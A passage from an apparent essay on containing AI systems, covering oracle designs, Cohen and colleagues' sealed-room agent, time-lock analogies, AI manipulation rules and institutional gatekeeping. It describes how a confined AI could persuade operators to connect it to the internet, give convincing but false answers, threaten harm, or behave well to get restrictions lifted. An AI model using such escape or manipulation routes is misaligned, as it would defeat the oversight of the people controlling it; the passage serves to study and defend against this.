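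People also have to do the work needed to score the hidden answers. If they ask whether a drug will be effective and the answer is hidden, they must still test the drug. They can't put the same question to a second oracle either, because the first might predict this and write its answer for a world in which people read the second one's reply.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design in which the AI has a real conversation with a human operator, who is in a sealed room with the computer. The operator reads the AI's messages, replies, and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards in it to zero. The AI chooses its messages only to maximise its total reward in the current episode.

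Suppose an episode has ten rewards, and the AI persuades the operator to leave after the third and connect it to the internet. The AI loses up to seven rewards and gets nothing in return, because the episode is over by the time the operator can do anything outside. If the operator leaves after the tenth reward, the AI loses nothing but still gains nothing. An ordinary reward-seeking AI would benefit from taking control of the world, since it could then give itself the highest reward indefinitely, but this one would gain nothing from power outside the room.

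The argument assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is closed, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that the AI's goals are limited to the current episode. Cohen and colleagues guarantee the last assumption by defining an algorithm with only such goals, but running it would take far too much computing power. Developers train real models instead, and can't yet verify that training has limited a model's goals in this way.

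The AI must also believe that its rewards can't be changed later. Cohen and colleagues consider an AI that suspects its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. Such an AI might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the number. To prevent this, they make the AI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to represent the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

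That last step is an assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. Among AI agents that did well on a set of standard test environments, the ones for larger environments used more memory. Given the assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that the AI will probably lose interest in outside power eventually. For the period before that, they argue only informally that the AI would learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens.

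Even if all the assumptions hold, the AI has a reason to manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards. It will therefore give the most convincing answer, which may not be the correct one. A critic of the design gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the AI will say no, because a yes would make the operator leave the room.

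Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of deception manageable, because people can discover the error later and try again. A team could test a proposed cure, find that it fails, and return knowing more. It could also use a new episode to ask for the best argument against the next proposal. But the AI would again give whatever argument sounded most convincing, so the team might need an argument against that one too, and so on.

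The AI might also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator rewards it. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. This works if operators know which of their actions would serve the AI. An operator could also leave strongly devoted to the AI, or with a harmful idea they want to spread. The AI wouldn't have planned any effect outside, but it might have produced the devotion because devoted operators give higher rewards.

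### What the restrictions cost

An AI that can't influence anyone is useless, since even a correct answer helps only if someone acts on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this problem with the simplest safe design, in which the AI gets no reward and always shuts down before anyone reads its answer. An AI built this way has no reason to manipulate people or to help them.

The other designs make the AI less useful. A yes-or-no oracle can say whether a bridge design is sound but can't supply a better one. The sealed room works only for tasks whose results an operator can judge before leaving. None of these designs would let the AI act for people through tools, which is what people most often want from AI in 2026.

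Time locks cost much less. Clarke and McGrath estimate that fitting the first time-locked cash boxes in the betting shops cost A$360,000 and prevented about A$614,000 in thefts by the end of 1986. The only other drawback was that staff and customers had to wait. An institution could remove the release command from an AI's operator with almost as little disruption, because the operator could still read the AI's answers. Changing who can comply is therefore the best place to start, and restricting the answers needs a stronger justification.

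A developer that restricts its AI may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Robbers interviewed in Australia said they would turn to easier targets if a business improved its security, although Clarke and McGrath think people have exaggerated this problem. Alberta required the safes in every pharmacy, so none could save money by going without and none in the province was an easier target. AI developers compete across borders, and no single regulator can impose a rule on all of them.

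Existing AI rules only partly address manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Its definition includes influence on "high-stakes decision-makers", which would cover a gatekeeper, but companies can choose not to sign. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation focuses on misuse by people, and OpenAI's framework no longer covers persuasion. These provisions mostly concern how well a model can manipulate people and don't settle what the first people to talk to a new model should have the power to grant.

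### The new gatekeeper

Whoever installed the time lock can remove it. If an operator can't release the AI but a manager can change the rules, the manager is the gatekeeper. The same is true of the engineer who maintains the lock, the executive who decides the restrictions cost too much, and the officials who could repeal a law that requires them. OpenAI was able to drop persuasion from its framework because it had written the framework.

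The new gatekeeper is usually harder for the AI to reach. If the gatekeeper never talks to the AI, the AI has to persuade the operator, who must then persuade the gatekeeper. Suppose the operator gives in to 10% of attempts and then persuades the gatekeeper 5% of the time. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, but if the AI can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22%. The institution therefore also has to limit the number of attempts, for example by replacing any operator who asks for the rules to change.

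The AI can also influence managers without sending them a message. If it gives useful answers for a year and causes no trouble, they may conclude that the restrictions are unnecessary. That conclusion may be correct and well supported, but a dangerous AI could also behave well to get the restrictions lifted. A manager who sees only the results can't tell whether the AI is dangerous, just as a gatekeeper can't tell from a conversation.

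An institution can make loosening the restrictions harder than tightening them. Any one person might be able to shut the AI down, while removing a restriction would require several people from different organisations, a long wait and no contact with the AI in the meantime. Sharing authority this way makes a needed shutdown more likely and a mistaken loosening less likely. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of noticing a danger and acting on it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will stop the AI. Shutting down a safe AI by mistake would usually only cause a delay, but if a hospital or a power grid depended on it, the institution would need a backup first.

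The institution could also make a restriction permanent, for example by never building a connection between the AI's computer and the outside world, and by destroying the computer after a fixed period. Nobody could then grant a connection by typing a command, although someone might still be persuaded to build one. A more permanent restriction makes mistakes harder to correct, including the mistake of confining an AI that was safe all along.
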